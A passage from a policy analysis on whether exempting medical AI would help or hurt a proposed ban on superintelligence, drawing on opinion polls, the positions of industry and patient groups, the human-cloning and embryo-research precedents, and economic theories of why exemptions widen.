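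The survey did not include narrow medical tools as an alternative to either kind of AI. ControlAI's results in Britain did not include such a comparison either, although 16 lawmakers made it in a statement issued with the poll. According to the technology site BGR, they praised "specialised AIs – such as those advancing science and medicine" and contrasted them with superintelligence.

### Whether an exemption would add support

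Many people want cures from AI and also want to hold it back. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 57% thought nobody should develop it, at least until it is proven safe. Those figures add up to 140%, so at least 40% of respondents held both views. By the same arithmetic, at least 22% held both views about superhuman AI.

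These people already favour holding AI back without a medical exemption. An exemption might make them more committed, but it adds support only if it persuades people who would otherwise be opposed or undecided. Those groups made up 32% of voters in the Data for Progress poll, so a five-point gain would mean persuading about one in six of them. People who oppose the ban because of competition with China, or because they distrust a new federal department, have no reason to change their minds if medicine is exempt.

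One comparison within the Future of Life Institute's survey suggests that the wish for cures may not be a major obstacle to public support for a ban. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on how much they knew about current AI. Among the most knowledgeable, 91% saw curing diseases as a good reason to build expert-level AI, but 71% rejected building it under current conditions. Among the least knowledgeable, the figures were 68% and 45%. If hope for cures were the main reason people didn't support a ban, the group that valued cures most should have been the least opposed to development. But the groups also differed in age, education and income, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

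A medical exemption could even reduce support for a ban. Some of the 30% who never want superhuman AI might see it as a loophole. Other voters might assume that a law needing a medical exemption is broad enough to threaten medicine.

### The experiment that is needed

None of these surveys compares support for a ban with and without a medical clause. A pollster could do so by randomly giving each respondent one version of the same question. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and hopes for medicine, so any difference beyond chance comes from the wording. The basic question could be: "Would you support or oppose a law banning the development of AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks?" Three versions would be useful:

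- **Plain ban:** the question alone.
- **Exemption:** the question, preceded by "The law would exempt AI developed for medical research."
- **Scope limit:** the question, preceded by "The law would not affect AI tools built for particular tasks, such as reading medical scans."

Comparing the first two versions measures the effect of the exemption. The third version tests a scope limit, because the definitions in current bills already mostly exclude medicine and campaigners can truthfully say so. If the scope limit raised support as much as the exemption did, campaigners could win the same votes without giving lobbyists an exemption to widen.

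The number of respondents needed for each version follows from a standard formula:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is support for the plain ban and p₂ is support for the version with the exemption. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the survey an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Most of the polls that asked directly about a ban found support around 60%, so a five-point gain would take it to 65%:

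n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,470

That would be enough for a perfect random sample, but real pollsters have to give some respondents more weight than others to match the population, which makes the results less precise. Annenberg estimated that its summer survey needed 1.67 times as many people as a perfect sample to be equally precise. With the same adjustment, each version needs about 2,450 respondents, for a total of 4,900 for the first two versions and 7,350 for all three. If Annenberg had split its 1,330 respondents between two versions, it could have reliably detected only a difference of about ten points or more.

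Smaller effects need much larger samples. Detecting a two-point gain would take about 31,000 people across two versions. Testing whether the exemption works five points better on one half of the public than on the other, such as older people compared with younger ones, takes about four times the basic sample, or nearly 20,000 people.

A pollster could save money by asking the same people about the ban twice, first without the exemption and then with it, much as AIPI asked the same voters about several pairs of policies. But respondents would notice the change. Some would repeat their first answer to appear consistent, and others would guess that the exemption was supposed to change their minds.

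The pollster should also test the exemption against an opponent's reply, since voters in a real campaign would hear one. In July and August 2025, the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland had 1,202 adults weigh arguments for and against AI regulation before answering. They were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five domestic proposals. The pollster could similarly tell half of each group that companies might use a medical exemption to keep building the systems the law is meant to stop. If the exemption gained five points among respondents who did not hear that warning but none among those who did, campaigners could not count on it to win votes.

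## Does an exemption win over industry, patient groups and legislators?

Supporters of a medical exemption see it as a trade. The ban leaves alone the use of AI that a group cares about, and in return the group supports the ban or stops fighting it. The trade works only if all of these are true:

1. The group values the activity that the exemption protects.
2. It would oppose the ban without the exemption.
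3. The exemption is enough to change its position.
4. Its support, or its silence, decides whether the ban passes.
5. The exemption loses no more supporters than it gains.

Suppose a ban needs 51 votes in a chamber of 100 and has 47. An exemption that wins seven members and loses two brings the total to 52, and the ban passes. If the exemption loses four instead, the ban gets 50 votes and fails despite the net gain. If the ban already had 55 votes, its sponsors would have made a concession they didn't need.

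### Companies that make medical AI

It is not clear that companies that sell specialised medical software would fight a superintelligence ban. They mostly ask governments for simpler product regulation. MedTech Europe, the device makers' trade association, complains of overlapping and fragmented rules for connected devices and diagnostic software in *Europe’s health innovation needs true digital simplification* (2025). It made a similar complaint about the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, in a letter it signed in March 2026 with Digital Europe and 44 other associations, according to its *Joint industry statement on the AI Omnibus* (2026). In the United States, the Healthcare Leadership Council wants a single federal standard that would override state AI rules.

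A company whose software only reads scans would lose nothing under a ban limited to superintelligence. It has little reason to oppose such a ban or to spend money supporting it, so an exemption would probably just keep it neutral.

Companies that build their products on someone else's general model are more exposed. The MIRI draft treaty would stop their suppliers from training new models above its threshold, so the products would no longer improve through upgrades to the underlying model. To help these companies, an exemption for medical AI would have to cover the supplier's training run, but the supplier sells the same model to banks and advertisers.

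### AI laboratories

The laboratories that build the most capable general models would lose the product they are working toward, and they rely on medicine to explain why it is worth having. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Dario Amodei told investors in Anthropic's stock market listing that AI could cure cancer within a decade. Doctors and Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called the timeline impossible.

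An exemption limited to specialised tools would be of little use to a laboratory in this position. An exemption for any AI meant to cure disease would allow nearly everything it wants to build, since its leaders already describe their most advanced systems that way. It is hard to think of wording that would win a laboratory's support and still ban the systems it wants to build.

Some laboratory leaders have named a different condition for slowing down, that their rivals do so too. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, cites two of them. Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were also pausing. A month later, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. These remarks commit neither man to anything while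 no such agreement exists. But Casar has heard the same objection to his bill, and a medical exemption does not address it. He told reporters that some people, including in the tech industry, had resisted a compulsory American pause without an international agreement, according to Roll Call.

The people in the industry who do support the bill didn't need an exemption either. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill because superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong", according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). He supports a ban even though he accepts that the technology might bring enormous benefits.

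Think tanks that oppose restrictions also make the medical argument, but usually as one of several. Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warned in August that pausing AI would stop breakthroughs in biotechnology, end a surge in new businesses founded by young people and prevent improvements in public services. ITIF cites productivity, household costs and competition with China as well as medicine. If a bill exempted medical AI completely, most of both organisations' arguments would still apply.

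### Patient groups

As of early December 2026, no cancer, rare-disease or similar patient organisation appears to have taken a public position on banning superintelligence. Several have commented on AI regulation, saying they want both access to medical AI and strong rules for it.

ACS CAN (2026), the advocacy arm of the American Cancer Society, asked the US health secretary in a February letter for AI oversight that depends on risk. AI for drug discovery or for finding patients who qualify for a trial would face light rules, because the group considers the risk minimal. Software that reads scans, advises doctors or talks to patients would face closer scrutiny. The group also asked for qualified humans to make the final decision when an insurer uses AI to approve or refuse treatment.

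This ranking is awkward for campaigners, who use scan-reading software as their example of a harmless tool. ACS CAN would regulate that software more strictly because a mistake reaches a patient directly. It wants the lightest rules for drug discovery, where a company has the best argument for a very large model. Both rankings make sense, because ACS CAN is concerned with harm to individual patients and the campaigners with loss of control over AI. But an exemption written to please ACS CAN would start with the research that is hardest to keep narrow.

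The National Health Council (2025), an American umbrella body, took a similar position in a statement to a House committee. It wants AI to support human decisions without replacing them, and it backs a bill that would speed up insurance coverage of new medical technology. Its more than 180 members include drug companies, device makers and insurers as well as patient organisations, so it doesn't speak only for patients. ACS CAN is also concerned about coverage, and says Medicare takes an average of 5.7 years to cover a new technology after regulators approve it. A limit on future general models is a distant concern for a patient waiting for that coverage.

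In Europe, patient organisations have argued against treating medical AI more leniently. The European Commission proposed to take medical devices out of the main scope of the AI Act and regulate them under medical device law. In April 2026, the European Patients' Forum's *EPF's position on the European Commission's proposal for regulations to simplify rules* (2026) welcomed having a single assessment for each device. But it objected that the device rules no longer contained the AI Act's most important requirements, such as human oversight, and called restoring them a priority. In July, organisations of doctors, hospitals, pharmacists and consumers went further. Their open letter, *The AI Act must keep regulating AI-embedded medical devices* (2026), published by CPME, the European doctors' association, calls the proposal "an unacceptable rollback".

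These groups are not hostile to medical AI. The European Patients' Forum's *AI Survey Report 2026* (2026) found that 98% of the 874 respondents to its patient survey thought AI could benefit health care, although people who choose to answer such a survey may be more interested in AI than most patients. The European dispute shows that "exempt medicine" can sound to patients like a loss of protection, but it does not show that these groups would reject an exemption from a superintelligence ban. The AI Act mostly imposes safety duties on medical devices, and an organisation can want those duties to apply while also wanting the devices to stay legal.

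Some campaigners would read a medical exemption as freeing medical AI from regulation. *Regulate AI in Healthcare*, a petition from the American digital rights group Fight for the Future, asks for protection against harmful medical AI, which it says reinforces discrimination and helps authorities track pregnancies and abortions. People who signed it might support a superintelligence ban, but an exemption they read this way could put them off. A sponsor could reduce this risk by stating that the exemption lifts only the ban and that all other health law still applies.

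Patient groups may have said nothing about a ban for ordinary reasons. The American bill is a few months old and unlikely to pass soon, and the groups have little money to spare. The European Patients' Forum says patient organisations can't even prioritise the EU committee on medical devices, because the Commission stopped funding their running costs. The groups' silence means nobody yet knows whether they would oppose a ban that had no exemption.

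Patient groups might oppose a ban if it affected the AI that patients already use. Flinn (2026), in *Patients With Cancer Are Building AI Tools to Provide Second Opinions*, reports that families increasingly use general-purpose chatbots to manage referrals, appointments and forms. Others are building open-source tools that explain a diagnosis or rank possible treatments from a tumour's genes. No regulator has cleared these tools. An exemption for approved medical software would cover neither the chatbots nor these tools. If the precursor rules in the Sanders-Casar bill outlawed today's general models, as Reason says they would, these families would lose tools they rely on.

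### Legislators

The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that one might expect to be an early ally, did not endorse the bill despite Casar's assurance that it leaves room for "medical breakthroughs." Three weeks before the sponsors unveiled the text, the group's chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, published an article calling for an "enforceable, verifiable" agreement between Trump and Xi, according to Roll Call. In his statement on the bill, Steinhauser does not name the changes he wants, but nothing in it suggests that medicine was the obstacle.

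Competition with China seems to matter more to legislators, including some Democrats. *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* (2026), an opinion article from the office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat, responds to Sanders's earlier proposal to halt data center construction. Liccardo argues that slowing innovation would let China write the rules for the next century, a concern that a medical exemption wouldn't address.

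Ending debate on a bill in the Senate normally takes 60 votes, and Democrats and their allies held 47 seats in 2026, so even with all their votes the ban would have needed 13 Republicans. Fortune reports that Congress has struggled to agree on much milder AI rules. Legislators who want to look active can also support other plans. Governors Wes Moore of Maryland and Gavin Newsom of California, both possible presidential candidates, each announced measures to regulate AI without banning it in the same month as the Sanders-Casar bill.

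No member of Congress appears to have offered to vote for the ban if it exempted medicine. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, so there are no past votes on such a ban, though there are many on human cloning.

### Human cloning

After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, nearly every government agreed that nobody should clone a human baby, but they disagreed about medical research that begins in the same way. Both start when a scientist replaces the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a person's body cell. The egg can then start to develop as an embryo. In reproductive cloning, scientists would implant the embryo in a womb. In research cloning, they instead take stem cells from the embryo after about five days, which destroys it. They hoped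 to grow replacement tissue from these cells for people with diabetes, Parkinson's disease or spinal injuries.

Legislators therefore had to choose between banning the technique altogether and banning only its use to make babies. The second option amounts to a ban with a medical research exemption.

| Body and date | Proposal | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US House, July 2001 | Ban all human cloning | 265 | 162 | Passed the House |
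| Same day | Ban only reproductive cloning | 178 | 249 | Rejected |
| US House, February 2003 | Ban all human cloning | 241 | 155 | Passed the House |
| Same day | Ban only reproductive cloning | 174 | 231 | Rejected |
| US House, June 2007 | Ban only reproductive cloning | 204 | 213 | Rejected |
| UN legal committee, November 2003 | Postpone treaty talks for two years | 80 | 79 | Passed |
| UN General Assembly, March 2005 | Non-binding declaration against human cloning | 84 | 34 | Passed, with 37 abstentions |
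| UK House of Commons, December 2000 | Allow more kinds of embryo research, including research cloning | 366 | 174 | Passed |

American patient groups fought hard for the exemption. The Juvenile Diabetes Research Foundation, the Parkinson's Action Network and the Christopher Reeve Paralysis Foundation joined universities and scientific societies in the Coalition for the Advancement of Medical Research. They opposed the total ban and supported Senate bills that outlawed only reproductive cloning. Reeve, an actor paralysed in a riding accident, testified to the Senate in 2002. The biotechnology industry took the same position, since hardly any company wanted to offer reproductive cloning.

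The exemption also won over at least one important legislator. Orrin Hatch, a Republican senator from Utah who opposed abortion, became a leading sponsor of the version of the cloning ban that protected research into cures. His sponsorship made the bill harder to dismiss as a liberal project.

But the exemption also drove away supporters. The National Right to Life Committee and the Catholic bishops wanted a ban more than almost anyone, yet they opposed the version with an exemption. In their view, it allowed scientists to create human embryos and then required them to destroy those embryos, which was worse than having no law. President George W. Bush also insisted on a total ban. Neither side could find 60 votes in the Senate, which never voted on either bill. The version with the exemption came closest in 2007, when House leaders brought it up under a fast procedure that required a two-thirds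 majority, but it fell five votes short of even a simple majority. The United States still has no federal law against cloning a baby, although almost everyone in these debates said they wanted such a law.

The same thing happened at the United Nations. France and Germany proposed a treaty in 2001 that would ban only reproductive cloning, because they thought all countries could agree on it. The United States, Costa Rica and dozens of other countries, many of them Catholic, insisted on banning research cloning too. After the one-vote decision to postpone, governments gave up on a treaty. The declaration they adopted in 2005 asks countries to prohibit human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life, a phrase vague enough for each side to interpret its own way. Britain, China, France and others voted against it, and Britain said it would continue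 research cloning.

Britain decided to allow embryo research before it had to deal with cloning. In 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to prevent research on human embryos, but it ran out of parliamentary time. Scientists and families affected by infertility and inherited disease then campaigned for licensed research, and in 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow it. The resulting law created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses each project. When the High Court ruled in November 2001 that cloned embryos fell outside this law, Parliament took less than three weeks to pass a separate ban on implanting one in a woman. Researchers had no reason to fight that ban, because their work was already legal or soon would be. The HFEA issued its first licence for research cloning in 2004.

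The cloning debate supports part of the case for a medical exemption. Patient groups opposed a ban that would stop research they valued, supported one that wouldn't, and helped block the total ban in the Senate. They became active once a bill threatened specific experiments, which suggests that their present silence about superintelligence could end quickly. This is probably the best reason for campaigners to address medicine early, because an exemption or a clear scope limit might prevent a fight later even if it wins few votes today.

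A superintelligence ban with an exemption should be easier to pass than a cloning ban was in one respect, because the exemption would probably drive away fewer supporters. Abortion opponents objected to the exempt cloning research, but most people who want to ban superintelligence do not object to medical AI. Even the MIRI draft, which is stricter than the American and British bills, lets its authorities grant exemptions for medical technology. Supporters might still leave if they feared that companies would abuse the exemption.

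Industry opposition to a superintelligence ban is much greater, however, because the AI laboratories want what the ban forbids and are some of the richest companies in the world. The biotechnology companies wanted to do research and were happy to accept a ban on creating babies, so a research exemption gave them everything they had asked for.

### The 14-day limit on embryo research

Britain's 1990 law permitting embryo research set a limit that critics of exemptions can learn from. Nobody may keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days. A committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock had proposed this limit in 1984. At around 14 days, an embryo forms the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks the start of the body's layout, and after that it can no longer split into twins. The committee also wanted a number because people could count days without first agreeing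 on when an embryo acquires moral status. Many other countries adopted the same limit, in law or in professional guidelines.

The range of research allowed within those 14 days grew considerably. The 1990 law allowed research for five purposes, mainly related to infertility, miscarriage, contraception and inherited disorders, and let ministers add more with Parliament's approval. The vote in December 2000 added research into serious disease, which opened the way to research cloning. In 2008 Parliament allowed scientists to create embryos that combined human and animal material. An abortion opponent who had accepted the 1990 law as a compromise could fairly say that its scope had expanded twice in 18 years.

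The ban on cloned babies held throughout, and there is no confirmed case anywhere of a cloned human being. Much of the pressure on the ban disappeared after 2006, when Shinya Yamanaka found a way to turn ordinary body cells into something like embryonic stem cells without using eggs or embryos. Most laboratories switched to his method. The British ban therefore never faced researchers or companies with a strong reason to break it.

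The 14-day limit also held for decades, but for most of that time nobody could break it because embryos in the laboratory generally died after about a week. In 2016, teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University kept them alive for 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the limit. Scientists then had a practical reason to want a longer limit, because many miscarriages and birth defects begin in the third and fourth weeks of development, which researchers can rarely observe.

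The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, dropped its ban on going past 14 days in May 2021. It now says an oversight body could consider such experiments case by case where the law allows and the public broadly supports them. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, and in November 2024 the HFEA, which enforces the limit in Britain, asked Parliament to make the same change. The limit had gone unchallenged in practice for 26 years, and this request came within the next eight.

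The researchers have good medical reasons for proposing 28 days, and the regulator recommended it openly, so the proposal doesn't show that anyone acted in bad faith. Only Parliament can change the number of days, whereas ministers could add research purposes through a much quicker procedure, which may partly explain why the purposes changed first. A limit on training compute would come under pressure much sooner, because companies already train models above the thresholds in the MIRI draft.

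## Exemption creep and the economic theory of why exemptions widen

Exemption creep is growth over time in what an exemption permits in practice, whether or not its text changes. Critics of a medical exemption from a superintelligence ban expect this to happen, and economists have a well-known theory of why it might. A few companies gain a lot from a wider exemption while everyone else loses a little each, so the companies do most of the lobbying. The theory explains well who asks for exemptions and why old ones are hard to remove, but it is less reliable for predicting that an exemption will keep growing.

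### Five kinds of creep

Suppose a law bans superintelligence but exempts "AI for medical research". The exemption could grow in five ways:

| Kind of creep | How the medical exemption could grow | An instance from another field |
|---|---|---|
| Amended text | The legislature adds agricultural research | Parliament added serious disease to the permitted purposes of British embryo research |
| Broader reading | A regulator decides that a general chatbot counts if doctors use it | The US drug regulator has used guidance documents to leave more medical software unregulated |
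| Growing volume | Exempt training runs rise from five a year to 500 | Factories make more ozone-depleting chemicals for an exempt use, as raw material for other products |
| Relabelling | A company calls its general model a drug-discovery system | Japan hunted whales under research permits that an international court ruled were not for scientific research |
| Changed opinion | People get used to powerful exempt systems and stop supporting the ban | Many US states allowed medical cannabis first and recreational cannabis later |

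Amending a law takes a public vote, so opponents get a chance to object. A broader reading of the existing law needs only an official's decision. The volume of exempt activity can grow without anyone deciding to widen the exemption, because the exempt business does well, and a company can relabel its own product to fit the exemption. Economic theories of lobbying therefore explain amendments and broader readings best. They are much less useful for explaining why a regulator approves 500 applications from companies that really do qualify.

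### Creep and justified revision

A legislature can also widen an exemption for good reasons, and bans can creep too. In *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, the economist John Kay (2004) points out that rules meant to protect taxi passengers tend to spread, writing that "Regulation creeps". If a superintelligence ban spread to software that nobody had worried about when it passed, widening the medical exemption might only restore what legislators intended.

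Three questions help to separate a justified revision from creep that weakens a ban:

1. Has anyone learned something new since the legislature wrote the exemption?
2. Is the new evidence about the danger that the ban is supposed to prevent?
3. Would the same officials have narrowed the exemption if the evidence had gone the other way?

A law might exempt biology models trained with up to 10^24 operations. If researchers then tested forty larger models and found that none could plan, hack or do AI research, raising the limit would be justified, provided that officials would have lowered it if the models had been good at hacking. Raising it because a company had already paid for a bigger data center would not be justified.

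The difficult case is new evidence that a larger model would find more drugs, which concerns the benefits and doesn't show that the model is any safer. Similarly, the new evidence for the proposed 28-day limit on embryo research is about what scientists could learn and doesn't answer the moral objection. A legislature may reasonably accept more risk for more benefit, but it should defend that decision as a trade-off instead of presenting it as a technical update.

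The third question is hard to answer from a single decision, but an authority's record is more informative. An authority that has widened an exemption thirty times and never narrowed it probably isn't just following the evidence.

### Why a few companies can outlobby the public

The economist Mancur Olson explained in the 1960s why people who want the same thing often do nothing about it. *Collective action* (Olson, 2008) starts from the fact that everyone in a group benefits from successful lobbying, including those who didn't help pay for it. If ten companies would share a benefit equally, each gets a tenth of whatever its own efforts achieve. In a group of a million, each member gets a millionth, so they might as well leave the work to someone else.

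Large groups can overcome this problem by offering rewards that only members receive, which Olson calls selective incentives. Associations of doctors and lawyers offer journals, insurance and referrals. Consumers have nothing comparable, and Olson observes that no major country has most of its consumers in an organization that works mainly for them. A medical exemption would therefore benefit some groups that are already well organized.

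George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, applied similar reasoning in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), arguing that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. One of his examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Across the country, limits were looser where railroads had less to fear from trucks and where more farmers owned trucks.

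According to Stigler, voters tolerate rules that favour particular industries because a policy that costs them very little isn't worth the trouble of learning about. But a politician who refuses favours to ten large industries gives all ten a reason to fund an opponent.

Suppose a company wants the authorities to widen a medical exemption to cover its new general-purpose model. The change is worth $200 million to the company and costs 100 million people $3 each. The public loses $300 million, so the country is $100 million worse off.

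For $5 million, the company can hire lobbyists who raise its chance of winning the $200 million by ten percentage points. That increase is worth $20 million on average, so the company expects to come out $15 million ahead. An ordinary person has only $3 at stake. If a letter to a legislator has a one-in-a-million chance of changing the outcome, writing it is worth three ten-thousandths of a cent to that person.

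Someone will pay for a whole campaign alone if

their share of the group's benefit > cost of the campaign ÷ benefit to the whole group

The company keeps the entire benefit, so its share is 1, and the cost is a quarter of the benefit. Suppose the public could cancel out the lobbyists with a $5 million campaign of its own. That would save 10% of $300 million, or $30 million, so the campaign would cost only a sixth of the benefit. But each person's share of the benefit is one hundred-millionth. The $300 million loss doesn't stop the company because nobody bears enough of it to pay for the campaign. A single rival that stood to lose all $300 million would have more reason to lobby than the company does.

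In a real dispute over AI, a wider exemption would mostly add to the public's risk, not its expenses. American agencies value preventing one death at about $13 million when they weigh safety rules, so $3 is equivalent to roughly a one-in-four-million chance of dying. Nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe that precisely, so people could not tell whether a wider exemption had added risk equivalent to $3, nothing or far more.

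Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, refined Stigler's theory in 1976. Yandle (1999), in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, summarises Peltzman's argument that no single group gets everything it wants, because officials have to balance competing demands. A politician might widen an exemption until widening it further would lose as much support as it gained. The exemption would then stop growing until something changed the balance, such as a scandal or a medical breakthrough.

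Companies that already have an exemption may not want it extended to their competitors. Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to try to keep new competitors out. Peltzman gives a medical example, reported in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Proving that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large companies can afford it more easily than small ones. A laboratory with the only permit to train very large biology models would probably want permission for more training runs, but it wouldn't want its rivals to get permits.

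### Why exemptions are hard to remove

Gordon Tullock, a founder of public choice theory, which applies economics to politics, asked why so many programs designed to help an industry don't seem to make it richer. In *The Transitional Gains Trap*, Tullock (1975) answers that the gains go to whoever is in the industry when the program starts. The price of entering the industry then rises to reflect the privilege, so later owners earn only a normal return but would still lose heavily if the program ended. Offsetting Behaviour's *No transitional gains traps?* (2012) lists several privileges that people buy and sell this way, including Canadian dairy quotas and New York taxi medallions, the permits needed to run a cab.

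Say an exemption brings a company an extra $20 million a year, and investors expect a 10% return. The exemption adds $200 million to the company's price. The founders sell and keep the $200 million. The new owners receive $20 million a year on the $200 million they paid, which is no more than they could have earned elsewhere. If the legislature repeals the exemption, the new owners lose $200 million without having made an unusual profit. They would fight repeal hard, and many people would sympathise with them. AI companies pay many of their employees partly in shares, so some of the loss would fall on people who had no part in obtaining the exemption.

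Tullock's argument explains why exemptions last, not why they widen. But if each widening is hard to reverse, even occasional ones add up.

Tax deductions are a close parallel, because they exempt some income from tax. McKenzie (2017) applied Tullock's argument to them when Republicans in Congress proposed a tax reform in November 2017. That year Congress capped the deduction for state and local taxes at $10,000 and, for new mortgages only, lowered the limit on the debt that qualifies for the mortgage interest deduction. In 2025 it temporarily raised the $10,000 cap to $40,000 for most taxpayers. Exemptions can therefore shrink even when millions of people rely on them, though the people affected may later regain some of the benefit.

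A government can also end a privilege by buying out its holders. In 2004 Congress ended US tobacco quotas, which limited who could grow the crop, and paid the quota owners and growers about $10 billion. Offsetting Behaviour agrees with the economist Don Wittman that the trap is a bit of a puzzle. Buyouts help explain why, since both sides could gain from a deal if ending a privilege saves the public more than it costs the holders. But compensating the owners of a leading AI laboratory would cost far more than buying out tobacco farmers.

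*Transitional Gains and Transfers* (Tullock, 1986) describes an unusual exception. Closing a state university would hurt its current students but help its graduates, whose degrees would become rarer. Companies that had already finished their exempt training runs would gain in the same way if the authorities stopped approving new ones. Campaigners might therefore find some industry support for freezing an exemption, but hardly any for withdrawing one.

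### Bootleggers and Baptists

A company asking for a favour does better if someone more sympathetic asks for the same thing. Yandle's 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* named this pattern after two groups that supported American laws closing bars on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because they had less competition when the bars were closed.

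Yandle's 1999 article adds that the bootleggers care mainly about the details. They would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but not a ban on drinking it. In 1977 Congress required every new coal power station, even one burning low-sulphur coal, to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke. Most environmental groups welcomed the law, and so did producers of high-sulphur coal, whose western competitors lost the advantage of cleaner coal.

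A medical exemption from a superintelligence ban could bring together a similar coalition. Patient groups could ask for larger models while a laboratory's lawyers suggest wording that also covers its commercial products. The laboratory wouldn't need to pay the patients. The best response would be to examine the wording, since a clause might help patients without covering everything the laboratory wants.

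Bans attract bootleggers too. The compute limits in the MIRI draft treaty apply only to new training, so a company that already had a good model would face fewer new competitors. It might quietly welcome the ban and resist exemptions for others.

Which moral argument works depends on who is in power. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper based on its author's experience in several administrations, finds the pattern under all of them but says the winning arguments vary dramatically from one to another. A government that cared more about competition with China than about medicine might widen a medical exemption for reasons of national strength.

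### How repeated requests add up

A company whose request fails can usually try again. Suppose lobbyists make ten requests a year for new exempt categories, and each has a 5% chance of success, independent of the others. The chance of at least one success is:

In one year: 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

In five years: 1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

On average, the lobbyists win half a category a year. If nobody ever removed a category, the number would grow without limit. But legislatures and regulators do sometimes close exemptions. Let *a* be the average number of categories added each year, here 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, and let *r* be the share of existing categories that the authorities remove each year. If there are *N* categories now, the expected number next year is:

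(1 − r) × N + a

The expected number stops changing when removals equal additions, so r × N = a. In the long run:

N = a ÷ r

With a removal rate of 5% a year, the long-run number is ten categories. A 10% rate gives five, and a 1% rate gives fifty. Halving the removal rate has the same long-run effect as doubling the number of successful requests. If Tullock is right that holders resist repeal, their resistance could matter as much as new lobbying. But growth is slow. Starting from one category with a 5% removal rate, the average reaches about 4.6 after ten years and 6.8 after twenty.

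The 92% depends heavily on treating the requests as independent. In practice, the same officials might decide all of them. Suppose the government is equally likely to be strict and refuse every request or lenient and grant each one with a probability of 10%. Each request still has a 5% chance on average, but if one government stays in power for all five years, the chance of at least one success falls to about 50%. Lobbyists may also get better at asking with practice, or run out of good cases.

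The number of categories is also a poor measure of how much they permit. One exemption for "general-purpose models used in research" could weaken a ban more than fifty exemptions for particular kinds of medical scanner.

### Evidence from tariff exemptions

American tariffs offer a good test of these theories, because thousands of companies have asked for exemptions and researchers can see which requests succeeded. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studied requests for exemption from the tariffs that the first Trump administration imposed on Chinese goods from 2018. The government approved 1,022 requests in the sample and rejected 5,993, a success rate of 14.6%. An approval raised the market value of the median company by about $51 million.

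Political connections helped companies win tariff exemptions. Companies that spent one standard deviation more on lobbying, a typical gap between companies, had a 2.15 percentage point higher chance of approval. The same increase in donations to Republicans raised the chance by 3.94 points, while donations to Democrats lowered it by 3.40 points. Fotak and colleagues measured spending from the 2016 election cycle, before the tariffs existed, so the spending wasn't a response to them. Connected companies could still have differed from others in ways the study missed.

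Fotak and colleagues estimate that without political connections, the government would have approved about 930 requests, roughly a tenth fewer. The effect on individual companies was larger than this total suggests, because some gained approvals through their donations and others lost them. But the exemption's overall size depended much more on other factors, including official criteria such as whether a company could buy the product outside China. This suggests that for a medical exemption, the conditions in the law could matter more than the number of lobbyists.

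Oversight may have mattered as well. Fotak and colleagues found no link between donations and approvals in a separate program for steel and aluminium tariffs. The Commerce Department ran that program under the supervision of an inspector general, while the program for Chinese goods had no effective outside oversight. The two programs differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that oversight made the difference.

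*Protection for Free?* (Ludema, Mayda and Mishra, 2013) examines an older process in which Congress suspends tariffs on particular products for two or three years at a time. It covers more than 1,400 bills from 1999 to 2006, each requested by one importing company. A government agency asked American producers of similar goods whether they objected, and about one bill in six drew opposition. Only about 20% of the opposed bills succeeded, compared with about 90% of the unopposed bills that met the official limit on lost revenue.

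In about two-thirds of the opposed cases, the objecting companies spent no money on politics, but their objections still greatly reduced the bill's chances. Two or more objectors reduced those chances more than one did, and the number of objectors mattered more than what either side spent. This suggests that opponents of a wider medical exemption could win without matching a laboratory's budget.

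They would have a harder task than the tariff opponents. Those objectors were local employers, and one member of Congress could block a bill because the whole package needed unanimous consent. The objectors also competed with the importer and would lose business if it won. An AI company that saw a rival obtain a medical exemption might instead ask for the same one. Opposition to a general exemption for medical AI would therefore have to come mostly from campaigners, scientists and unions.

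### Objections to the theory

Large groups organize more often than Olson's theory suggests. Oliver (2014), in *Paradox of Group Size*, points out that large groups have more resources and more potential contributors. In the example of the $200 million exemption, the public needs $5 million to match the company's lobbyists, and it would have enough if only one person in a hundred gave $5. Donors don't have to expect to get their money back. Several groups already campaign against superintelligence, and their supporters are worried about human extinction rather than losing $3. These groups would probably notice a proposal to widen an exemption.

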